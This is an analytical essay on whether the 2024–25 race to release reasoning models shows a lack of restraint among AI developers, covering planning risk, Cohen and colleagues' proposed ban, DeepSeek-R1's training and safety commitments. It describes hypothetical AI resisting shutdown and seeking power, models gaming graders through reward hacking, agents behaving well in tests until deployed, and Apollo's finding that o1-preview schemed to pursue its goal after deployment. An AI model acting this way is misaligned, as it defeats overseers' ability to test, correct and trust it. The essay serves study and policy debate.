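# Is the race to build reasoning models a fair test of AI developers' restraint?

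## Why has the spread of reasoning models been read as a test of restraint?

A reasoning model is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) trained to work through a problem in writing before answering it. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, five other developers in the United States and China had released their own. These models did much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, and the developers marketed them on those improvements.

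Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, had worried for years about AI systems that plan. One conceivable solution was for everyone to agree not to build them. If reasoning models are a step towards planning systems, the months after September 2024 look like a test of that solution, and the result is discouraging because hardly anyone held back. Whether the test was fair depends first on what "planning" means.

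### Planning as a search for high-scoring plans

Planning here means generating or considering several courses of action and choosing the one that scores best against a goal. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), an essay on how an advanced AI might work, breaks the process into parts. The system needs sensors, a way to act, and a way to update its picture of the world from new observations. A world model proposes sets of actions and simulates the future that each would probably lead to. A utility function then gives each simulated future a numerical score, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score.

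Suppose a company asks such a system to clear a backlog of customer complaints by Friday. It scores each plan by the share of complaints that will be closed by then. Three plans come up:

- Answering the complaints one by one, in order of arrival, scores 0.2.
- Grouping complaints about the same fault and writing one careful answer per group scores 0.7.
- Closing nearly all of them unread scores 0.9.

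The system picks the third, because 0.9 is the largest number. The company gets an empty inbox and a crowd of angry customers.

If the system had compared only the first two plans, it would have chosen the sensible one. Searching more widely led to a worse choice, for a reason that applies generally. The score of a plan *p* is S(*p*) = V(*p*) + E(*p*), where V is the plan's real value to the company and E is the error in the scoring rule. Picking the highest S favours plans with a high V, but also plans with a large positive E, and the more plans the system compares, the larger the error it is likely to encounter. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. If closing complaints unread is worth nothing to the company, its entire score of 0.9 is error. The number of available plans also grows very quickly with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000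 five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

Plenty of capable software does not plan. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, combined a neural network that suggested promising moves with a tree search that played out their consequences. With the search running, AlphaGo planned in a straightforward sense. It is much less clear that the network alone planned, since it went from a board position to a suggested move in a single pass.

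One worry about planning in a very capable system is the complaints example with higher stakes, where a powerful search finds whatever the scoring rule got wrong. Another is that, for many goals, plans in which the system keeps running and controls more resources score higher, since a system that has been switched off can't close complaints. A strong enough planner might therefore resist shutdown or gather power even if no one designed it to value either. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves. Even if a machine only writes down a plan for curing cancer and leaves humans to carry it out, someone still has to specify a search that finds powerful plans and leaves out the lethal ones. One speaker in the paper's dialogue doubts that training the machine to produce only reasonable-seeming plans would help, since the plans might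 then be harmful in hidden ways.

Thorstad, one critic of this worry, sets out the usual argument for it as a chain of premises in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The argument holds that powerful AI systems are possible and that there will be strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that many of these premises can be disputed, starting with whether the technology is feasible. Two of them, the incentives and the attractiveness of flawed systems, concern the people who build and deploy AI more than the AI itself, so the case for alarm included an assumption about developers' restraint before any reasoning model existed.

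### The exchange under Turner's essay

That assumption came up directly in 2022, in the comments on "Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs", an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, written with Garrett Baker. The essay argues against designs in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans, another part, the grader, rates them, and the actor aims only for a high rating. Turner argues that a clever actor of this kind will look for plans that fool the grader. He compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child grows cleverer, he learns what sways his mother's judgement and stops behaving like the first. In a follow-up essay, Turner said he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally intelligent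 actor.

One reply, probably by Paul Christiano, addressed what followed in practice. Filan (2021) had introduced Christiano in an interview the year before as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team. The reply starts from the premise that people might well use planning as a component of powerful AI. Its writer argues that there are reasons to expect such systems to disempower humanity, and that no known algorithm can safely replace planning. In the writer's view, the only approach remotely close to working is to keep a very similar planner and give it a utility function that does not reward disempowering people.

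The commenter took Turner to be recommending that nobody build AI that searches for high-scoring plans. The commenter conceded that this might be acceptable if planning turned out not to be an effective ingredient, or if "you can convince people not to build such systems because it is ...". The commenter added the condition that similar difficulties must not arise when an agent learns to plan internally, without a programmer writing search into its code. Otherwise researchers would still have to work out how to get the benefits of planning without the danger.

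Turner disputed this description of his view. "I don't think we can or need to avoid planning per se," he answered. He objected to particular design choices, above all making the grader's output the system's goal. His follow-up essay gives the example of a person who thinks of a few plans, chooses the one that seems best and acts on it. That person is planning, but is not searching for whatever plan would produce the highest possible rating in their own head. Turner also said he had no proposal for capturing the benefits of search without its risks.

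So the exchange includes a condition under which abstaining from planning might work, but nobody in it advocates abstaining. Readers can easily mistake that condition for a proposal that developers later ignored.

Another commenter argued that an AI that does not search for the best-scoring plan will lose a fair fight, for instance in the market, to a rival developer's AI that does. Turner called this exactly backwards, because a system that compares every possible plan wastes computation and must also protect its scoring rule from its own search. A third commenter thought exhaustive search was useless outside toy problems, because estimates of the far future are so uncertain that picking the highest one mostly selects noise. If either of them is right, developers have little reason to build the most alarming sort of planner, and restraint would not explain the absence of such systems. But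 every side in the thread accepted that a more modest planner, which considers a handful of options, could be useful.

### Six developers in 165 days

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before giving its final answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot starts answering at once. The chain of thought is text that works through the problem, often at length, with false starts and corrections. Developers produce this behaviour largely with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. Much of the extra computation is inference-time compute, which the model uses while answering rather than during training. The benefit depends on the task. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred o1-preview to the company's earlier model GPT-4o for programming and mathematical calculation, but not for simple text editing.

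Reasoning models had considerable commercial appeal. Some years earlier, Andy Jones had measured the trade-off between training and computation during play in the board game Hex. To reach a given playing strength, a tenfold increase in training could replace a roughly fifteenfold increase in computation during play. Because a training run uses vastly more computation than a single game, the fifteenfold increase during play adds far less computation than the tenfold increase in training. Games have a clear winner and suit search unusually well, so the trade-off is surely worse for messier work, but any developer short of computing power still had a reason to try.

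One reason people connected reasoning models with planning is that Jones used the extra computation in Hex for search. Another is a university lecture on the power of planning and search that Noam Brown gave in May 2024. Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had built expert-level systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy. The recording of his lecture appeared only in September, after o1-preview had come out.

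The table gives the day on which each developer released or first announced its model.

| Date | Developer | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba (Qwen team) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI | o3 (announcement) | 99 |
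| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

The first rival took 69 days to appear, and after that no gap between entries exceeded 31 days. The entries differed in kind. OpenAI announced o3 in December but did not release the full model to the public until April 2025. Some others were previews or experimental versions. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run it. Meta and the French developer Mistral released no reasoning model in the period, though neither presented this as caution.

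Release dates also don't show when each developer decided to start, which is the date that matters most for judging restraint. Sixty-nine days is not long to conceive, train and release a new kind of model. Some of the followers may have started before o1-preview appeared, and others may have found the technique easy to reproduce once they knew it worked. Either way, they had little time for a long pause over safety between the first release and their own.

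### From fast adoption to a broken ban

No single author seems to have set out the whole argument that runs from this timetable to a verdict on developers' restraint. Its parts exist separately, in the condition from the 2022 reply and in scattered remarks by critics, and nobody should have the assembled version pinned on them. It goes like this:

1. AI systems that search for high-scoring plans would be dangerous if they were capable enough.
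2. No safe substitute for planning is known, so one of the few remaining protections is for developers not to build such systems.
3. Reasoning models are a step towards such systems.
4. Developers knew, or could easily have known, that some researchers held these views.
5. Nearly every leading developer released a reasoning model within about five and a half months of the first.
6. Developers who adopt a profitable technique this readily, in the face of such warnings, would also adopt it if its danger were established and a rule forbade it.
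7. Therefore developers would not honour a ban on planning, and the protection in premise 2 is not available.

Premises 1 and 2 restate the worry about planning and the 2022 reply. The nearest support for the third comes from people worried about training for agency, which means rewarding a system for pursuing goals through its own actions. In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one participant says that such a training setup "could be a very bad idea", because "you train for agency, you might well get agency". This participant doesn't think it obvious that disaster would follow, only that the setup is more dangerous than pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The other person in the exchange says that many of those who fear such setups also expect them to be the best way to make general and powerful AI. If they are right, the dangerous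 method is also the profitable one, and a developer would give up a great deal by avoiding it.

Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, comes closest to the sixth premise. Gillen thinks that a system which truly simulated a person would be safe, since it would have that person's goals, but predicts that developers will not build one because doing so "would involve a massive tradeoff". This prediction concerns a different design, though, and Gillen does not mention a ban. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that developers who pass over a safer design because of such a tradeoff would also defy a ban.

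The objection is strongest against that step. In September 2024 no developer had promised to forgo planning or long chains of thought, and no law or agreement forbade them. The relevant experts also did not broadly agree that the technique was too dangerous to use. Alignment researchers disagreed about it, and Turner, whose essay prompted the reply about abstaining, thought that planning itself could not and need not be avoided. Developers could also point to safety benefits. A chain of thought that people can read might reveal a bad intention before the model acts on it. OpenAI also argued that reasoning models could be expected to behave better because of deliberative alignment, its method of teaching a model the text of its safety rules and training it to reason about them before answering. A developer that believed this could release a reasoning model in good conscience and still be willing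 to obey a ban on something it considered dangerous.

When there is no ban, a developer that would obey one can behave exactly like a developer that would break one. Similarly, how fast people drive on a road without a speed limit is poor evidence of how they would drive if it had one. On this view, premise 5 is true but barely supports the conclusion, because the same rush would have happened with either kind of developer.

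The objection does not defeat the whole argument. The 2022 reply set the condition that somebody "convince people" not to build planning systems. It never mentioned a ban, and persuasion fails differently from prohibition. If reasoning models do belong to the feared category, the timetable is decent evidence that by early 2025 nobody had persuaded the leading developers not to build them. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could have, because no organised attempt at persuasion preceded the releases. Even the first, more modest conclusion depends on premise 3, because releasing a model that does not plan cannot show a lack of restraint about planning.

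## Would a ban on planning have covered the reasoning models of 2024?

No country had banned planning by September 2024, but five researchers had proposed a ban and said what it should cover. In April of that year, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short policy article in *Science*, argued that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Its co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists working on AI risk. If the reasoning models released from September onwards fit the article's definition, the worry about developers' restraint has a solid basis.

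### What the proposal would forbid

The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period. If such an agent is very capable and people can withhold its reward, it has a strong incentive to take those people out of the loop, given the opportunity. Cohen and his co-authors think long-term planners in general have the same incentive, whether or not their goal takes the form of a reward.

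Michael Cohen, the lead author and a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the assumptions behind this in a Center for AI Policy podcast interview recorded on 6 September 2024, six days before o1-preview came out. He assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile. He also assumes that the agent does not rule out getting a high reward by tampering with the channel through which reward arrives, and that it can experiment with that channel without giving up much. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably attempt a takeover if a successful one is possible at all. He adds that he is describing a class of agents, not predicting which agents developers are likely to build.

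Cohen and his co-authors think that testing before release, the usual response to a risky product, cannot settle whether these agents are safe. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous, because the agent may take it. A test with a fake chance works only while the agent is fooled, and an agent that recognises the test has good reason to behave well until its developer deploys it. Cohen pointed out that even hundreds of papers showing that such tricks work on the best agents of the day would not apply to the first agent that saw through the trick. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes the problem as one of AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

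The ban therefore needs a threshold that does not depend on the agent's behaviour in a test. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the one in the *Science* article, which counts a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers used enough training resources that the dangerous capabilities might appear. The article gives no figure for how much is enough, and Osogami, a researcher at IBM, notes that training compute is the only specific criterion it suggests. In the interview, Cohen first mentioned a limit of "10 to the 20 something" operations, then "maybe 10 to the 30 something", and called the measure crude.

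Besides the ban, the authors want strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents. Cohen suggested that the United States could restrict other countries' access to them, or sign treaties with those countries and verify compliance. He accepted that the ban would cover some harmless systems, since nobody knows exactly where the line between safe and dangerous systems lies, and he wanted governments to relax it once researchers could show that a capable agent was safe.

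*Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed a version of the idea. It urged governments to prohibit long-term planning agents until developers could build transparent and fully controllable ones. Its definition covers systems *capable of* devising and executing complex, multi-step strategies, partly in pursuit of internal goals that their makers cannot see. The *Science* definition depends instead on what an algorithm was *designed* to do, a difference that matters for reasoning models.

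### Imitating people or maximising reward

In the interview, Cohen distinguished AI systems that imitate people from those that maximise reward, which he considers more dangerous. A program may need superhuman intelligence to predict a person's writing very accurately, but its text will be about as good at advancing a goal as what that person would have written. Cohen would therefore allow pure imitators, however capable they became.

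The chatbots of the time fell in between. Their developers trained them to predict human text and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. Cohen called the result "a kind of unholy hybrid". He counted these chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, because most of their ability came from imitation. He also thought it plausible that retraining an imitator towards a different objective could release abilities that went unused in imitation and lead to superhuman performance at some task.

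DeepSeek soon published something very like this. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to move away from human examples of reasoning because these cap a model's performance and keep it from finding better, "non-human-like" ways to solve problems. Cohen sees that same cap as the reason to trust a model that imitates humans.

### Training by comparing answers

OpenAI has never described the training of o1-preview in comparable detail, so DeepSeek's paper is the better guide to how a reasoning model comes about. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large language model that had learned to predict text. To produce a first version called R1-Zero, they repeated the following steps:

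1. Give the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics problem, and instruct it to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. Sample 16 responses to the same question. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.
3. Score every response with a fixed rule. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known solution. For programming, it runs the code against test cases. A further reward checks that the reasoning and the answer are in the required format.
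4. Compare each response's score with the rest of its group.
5. Adjust the model so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far any single update can move it.

The comparison in step 4 uses a short formula. If response *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

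If two of four responses to a question are right, and we ignore the format reward, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If only one answer is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The right answer then gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. When all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

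Each advantage applies to the whole response, including the chain of thought, so any habit of reasoning that tended to come before right answers became more common. This happened even though nobody told R1-Zero how to reason and the accuracy reward depended only on the final answer. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when rechecking its work.

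R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, further training on ordinary tasks, and rewards for helpful and harmless answers. R1 still depended heavily on imitation. In the team's early experiments with smaller language models, the same kind of reinforcement learning made responses longer and more repetitive without making them meaningfully more accurate. The method seems to draw out abilities that a large model has acquired from human text. R1 is therefore a hybrid in Cohen's sense, but reinforcement learning contributes far more to what it can do.

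### Where the search takes place

None of these steps contains a tree search like AlphaGo's, though the DeepSeek team tried to build one. They broke answers into smaller parts and used Monte Carlo tree search to explore different continuations. A second neural network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. But text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of Go, and when the researchers capped the number of continuations, the search tended to get stuck on answers that were better only than similar ones. The value model was also difficult to train well, so the team could not reproduce the cycle of self-improvement that had worked for Go.

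Another abandoned experiment used process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning rather than only the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They write that using a trained model as the judge inevitably led to reward hacking, in which the system found ways to score well without reasoning well. This was a mild form of Turner's problem with graders, and the team responded by choosing a grader that was harder to fool. Guo and colleagues caution that their failures do not rule out either method as a way to produce a good reasoning model.

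Developers can also search without a tree, by sampling many complete answers and taking the most common one or the one a grader rates highest. This resembles planning in that it compares finished options, but no answer builds on another. Taking the majority answer from 64 attempts raised the 2024 AIME score of GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot, only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with single attempts. Voting also raised R1's score, to 86.7%, but R1 had most of its lead over GPT-4o without it.

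That lead came from the chain of thought, where a model can start on one approach, find a contradiction, go back and try another. Given the complaints backlog from the previous section, a reasoning model might write that it could answer the messages one by one, then write that this would take past Friday, and switch to grouping them by fault. No outside program generates or scores the options. The model learns in training what to try next and when to stop. On a set of mathematics problems from 2024 competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

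The DeepSeek researchers call what they were encouraging "in-context search". They discarded the parts that anyone would recognise as a planner, but the remaining training still produced something that behaves a little like one. This is the internally learned planning that the 2022 commenter worried about, and a ban on search code alone would not cover it.

### How well the models planned

Early tests of how well o1-preview could plan gave mixed results. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (September 2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on PlanBench, a set of planning problems with answers that a program can verify. The model solved 97.8% of 600 problems from Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. The best ordinary language model had solved 62.6%.

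The researchers then disguised the same problems by giving the actions unrelated names, so that picking up a block might become "attack". Ordinary language models had solved fewer than 5% of these, and o1-preview solved 52.8%. On undisguised problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved fewer than a quarter. Conventional planning software solves all of these puzzles, disguised or not, because it doesn't rely on what the names mean. o1-preview was a much better planner than any earlier language model, but it was unreliable on long plans, and the proposed ban concerns the length of plans.

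Some evidence about R1 comes from a task that needs exploration rather than a fixed plan. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) had models discover new elements by combining ones they already had. R1 came close to human performance but did worse than o1. It repeated combinations less often than ordinary language models did, though it still seemed to explore less effectively than people. The result is some evidence of how well R1 chooses useful next actions, but very little evidence of how well it can pursue a goal for days.

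These scores are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used harder problems from an international planning competition and found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Disguising the names still lowered the language models' scores, but less than in earlier studies. By then AI developers had also connected reasoning models to tools and were running them as agents, which repeatedly act, check the result and continue. METR, which measures how long a task such agents can complete, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), meaning that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR considers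 its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

### The definition, clause by clause

The table applies the *Science* definition and its capability threshold to o1-preview, R1 and a 2026 agent that works on a project for hours. A system falls under the ban only if it meets every condition.

| Condition | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | A 2026 agent working for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to produce plans | Doubtful | Doubtful: designed to produce correct answers | Yes, if its developer built it to carry out projects |
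| Prefers plans by their expected effect on a goal | In part, within its chain of thought | In part, within its chain of thought | More clearly, since it can act and check the result |
| Plans over a long time horizon | No | No | Arguable |
| Capable enough to escape human control | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Much harder to rule out |

The first difficulty is the word "designed". DeepSeek could fairly have told a regulator that it rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming, and that the backtracking appeared by itself. The regulator could have replied by quoting the paper's remark about in-context search. Cohen's wording in the interview favours DeepSeek, because he spoke of stopping systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". The Centre for Future Generations' wording removes this defence because it is based on what a system can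 do. But it also requires the system to have opaque goals of its own, which would be even harder to establish for R1 than a designer's intention.

The clause about preferring plans fits better. When R1 drops one approach to a proof because another looks more likely to work, it is loosely choosing by expected success. But it does not reliably list and rank its options, so a court would have to decide how much of this behavior the clause covers. The clause almost literally describes a system that samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, even if the underlying model is an ordinary chatbot.

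The 2024 models clearly fall outside the definition on time horizon. They finished a task in the seconds or minutes it took to write an answer, and R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. In training, each of R1's responses earned its reward as soon as it was complete, and nothing that happened later could change that reward. In the interview, Cohen described a safer design called Boxed Myopic AI, in which an agent works inside a sealed room and pursues only reward from the current episode, which ends before anyone opens the door. R1 had no sealed room, but its training episodes were about as short-sighted as he could have wanted. Habits learned in short episodes may carry over to long tasks, but the definition is about what the algorithm prefers, and nothing in R1's training rewarded it for events beyond its answer.

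An agent that works for hours is a harder case because the definition sets no minimum planning horizon. The abstract of the *Science* article describes agents that plan over a long horizon "far more effectively than humans", and a day's programming is a short project for a person. But an agent that can pursue a goal for a day already has to deal with setbacks and interruptions from people. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats agency as a matter of degree, which grows with the complexity of the goals and environment and with how independently the system plans and acts. By that standard, a program that breaks into a computer network on its own is more of an agent than a chatbot advising a human hacker. The 2024 reasoning models were mostly closer to the chatbot.

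That leaves the capability threshold, where the reasoning models exposed a weakness in the proposal. A common rule of thumb, which Osogami also uses, estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of 10²⁵, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and the one the Centre for Future Generations chose for high-risk models.

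The reinforcement learning that followed added little to the total compute. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million responses. Even if all of them had run to the maximum permitted length, a similar estimate suggests they would have taken less than a tenth of the base model's training compute. Yet this training multiplied the AIME score by five. A limit on training compute would have treated the base model and R1-Zero as practically the same system.

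Osogami objects that a limit on training compute doesn't count the computation reasoning models do while they answer, which gives them much of their ability. He doubts that limiting this inference-time compute would work either, because several people may run the same agent in parallel, one run may reuse the stored results of another, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, and raise the limit gradually as experience shows that shorter sequences carry very low risk.

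How this rule would treat R1 depends on what counts as an action. Osogami writes that an action could be as small as uttering a word, in which case R1 took thousands on every hard problem. If only actions with effects outside the model count, R1 took only one per problem, which was its answer. The rule is easier to apply to an agent with tools, because its commands and messages can be counted. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) likewise proposes that regulators measure a system's agency directly and treat it as separate from its intelligence.

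### Outside the ban, but on the way to it

As written, the proposal would not have stopped the release of o1-preview or R1. Neither model meets its criterion for time horizon, and almost certainly neither meets its criterion for capability, while the proposal covers only models that meet both. A developer who fully accepted the *Science* article in April 2024 could have released a reasoning model that September without contradicting it.

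Defenders of the other reading can accept all of this and still object that reasoning models were the step that made long-term planners practical. Osogami takes roughly this view when he writes that the trend towards reasoning models "could eventually lead to" the agents that Cohen and his co-authors want to prohibit. The DeepSeek paper gives him some support. DeepSeek's researchers expected to add tool use in the next version, since a suitable training environment was "not hard to build", and thought that their method could in principle master any task that a program can check. The advantage formula does not depend on how long a task lasts. If a developer replaced the mathematics problem with a day's work on a piece of software and checked the result at the end, the same calculation would reward whatever planning led to success.

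The replacement was harder than that suggests. The DeepSeek researchers had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and they had no dependable reward for tasks such as writing, where correctness is a matter of judgement. Even so, developers soon built long-horizon agents, which someone looking at R1 in January 2025 could reasonably have thought were years away. They did this by extending reasoning models rather than replacing them, so the claim that these models were a step towards planning agents now looks right.

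But a ban on a system doesn't cover the steps towards it unless the rule includes them. The second half of the *Science* proposal, the controls on resources, might have covered those steps. In the interview, Cohen wanted regulators to estimate the resources and the "training regime" that a dangerous agent would require. A regulator who had listed large-scale reinforcement learning on top of a language model as part of that regime could have put o1-preview under supervision, even while allowing its release. In April 2024, however, the regulator would have had to guess which technique would matter, five months before OpenAI showed the public that this one did. By January 2025, DeepSeek had published its method and the finished model's weights, and controls on resources could no longer keep either from anyone with enough computing power to use them.

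## Was there an agreement or a safety consensus to break?

The *Science* proposal never became law, so no developer could break it. When developers released reasoning models, they might still have broken an agreement that existed by September 2024, either a law or a promise they had made in public. They might also have gone against a safety consensus, meaning broad agreement among the relevant experts that the technique was too dangerous to use. If neither existed, they might have ignored only individual warnings that other researchers disputed. Breaking an agreement reveals much more about how a developer treats rules than ignoring disputed warnings does, because somebody has warned against almost every new technology.

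### The pause that developers declined

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Bengio, Russell and thousands of others signed it. No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk also signed, and less than four months later he launched xAI, one of the six developers that went on to release reasoning models.

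Every developer turned down the letter's request, so critics cannot cite it as a broken promise. A six-month pause would also have ended in September 2023, a year before o1-preview came out. The letter is some evidence on the narrower question of whether developers can be persuaded to hold back, since well-known scientists asked them for a specific act of restraint and they carried on. But it concerned how powerful a system was, however it was trained, so a developer that thought a general halt unnecessary could still have agreed to give up one particular technique.

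### What developers promised instead

Four months after the letter, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies them to models more powerful overall than any that companies had released by then. The companies promised to red-team each such model, which means having people attack it to find dangerous behaviour. The testers would look especially at weapons, hacking, the use of tools and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what new models could and could not do, and study harms such as discrimination.

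None of these promises limits how a company may train a model. The eighth even commits the companies to developing and deploying frontier AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. A company that trained a model by large-scale reinforcement learning, had testers attack it and published a report on it was well within the terms.

In December 2023, OpenAI added its own rule, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company scored each model, with and without safety measures, as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if the score with safety measures was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

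Planning does appear in the framework, at the top of the autonomy scale. A model is rated critical if, for example, it can support and copy itself on the internet with minimal human instruction, or do AI research with no human help. OpenAI explained that a self-copying model would be very difficult to control, might adapt to attempts to shut it down, and could probably make "unified, goal-directed plans" in many domains. This is close to the agent that Cohen and his co-authors fear, and OpenAI's rule would have required it to stop developing one. But the rule depended on what a model could already do, so OpenAI could still use a training method that might lead to such a model, as long as it kept measuring the model's abilities during development.

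At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised more. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. In the extreme case, if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, another co-author of the *Science* article, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Bengio added that governments would obviously have to add regulation.

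The promise made in Seoul was a real promise of restraint, but it did little to constrain the race to build reasoning models. Each company was to choose its own thresholds and publish them by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Six of the eight releases and announcements in the timetable came before that deadline. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were among the sixteen companies that signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, the first two companies to follow OpenAI with a reasoning model, were not.

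The signatories could have listed a training method among their intolerable risks, because the text let them base thresholds on any relevant risk factor, but they don't seem to have done so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and identifies nine common elements. Nine of the policies include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight include conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements is a limit on training methods. The comparison could miss a rule that only one company had adopted, but it shows that giving up a method was not common practice, even fifteen months after o1-preview.

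Binding law was no stricter. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties, such as allowing outside testing, on developers of powerful models. Bengio's *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) supported it as a "light touch and measured first step". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September (AI Safety Newsletter, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*), seventeen days after OpenAI released o1-preview. The European Union's AI Act was already in force, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

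### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI disclosed that o1-preview brought new risks. In the system card, a report on safety tests that accompanies a new model, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview a medium risk overall. It scored low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium for persuasion and weapons. The weapons score was medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Medium was the highest score at which OpenAI's framework allowed a release. One critic objected that OpenAI had relied on multiple-choice tests of the biological risk instead of waiting for the results of a hands-on laboratory test.

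METR tested how well the model could work on its own. It received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview on 3 September. Its evaluation ended on 9 September, three days before the release. On METR's tasks, o1-preview did no better than the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" its capabilities. The model reasoned and planned well, small changes to the software around it improved its results substantially, and many of its failures looked fixable. A few more weeks of work might have produced a much more capable agent from the same model.

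Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, checked o1-preview for scheming, which it defined as gaming human oversight to achieve a goal. Its testers strongly nudged the model towards a goal such as economic growth and let it discover a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In one version, the model also found evidence that the developers would deploy it only if it followed their wishes. In the other, it found that they had already deployed it and were hardly watching. In the first version, o1-preview sometimes chose the developers' preferred strategy and explained in writing that it could pursue its own goal after deployment. Apollo concluded that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. It did not believe that o1-preview could cause a catastrophe this way, though its tests could not definitively rule that out.

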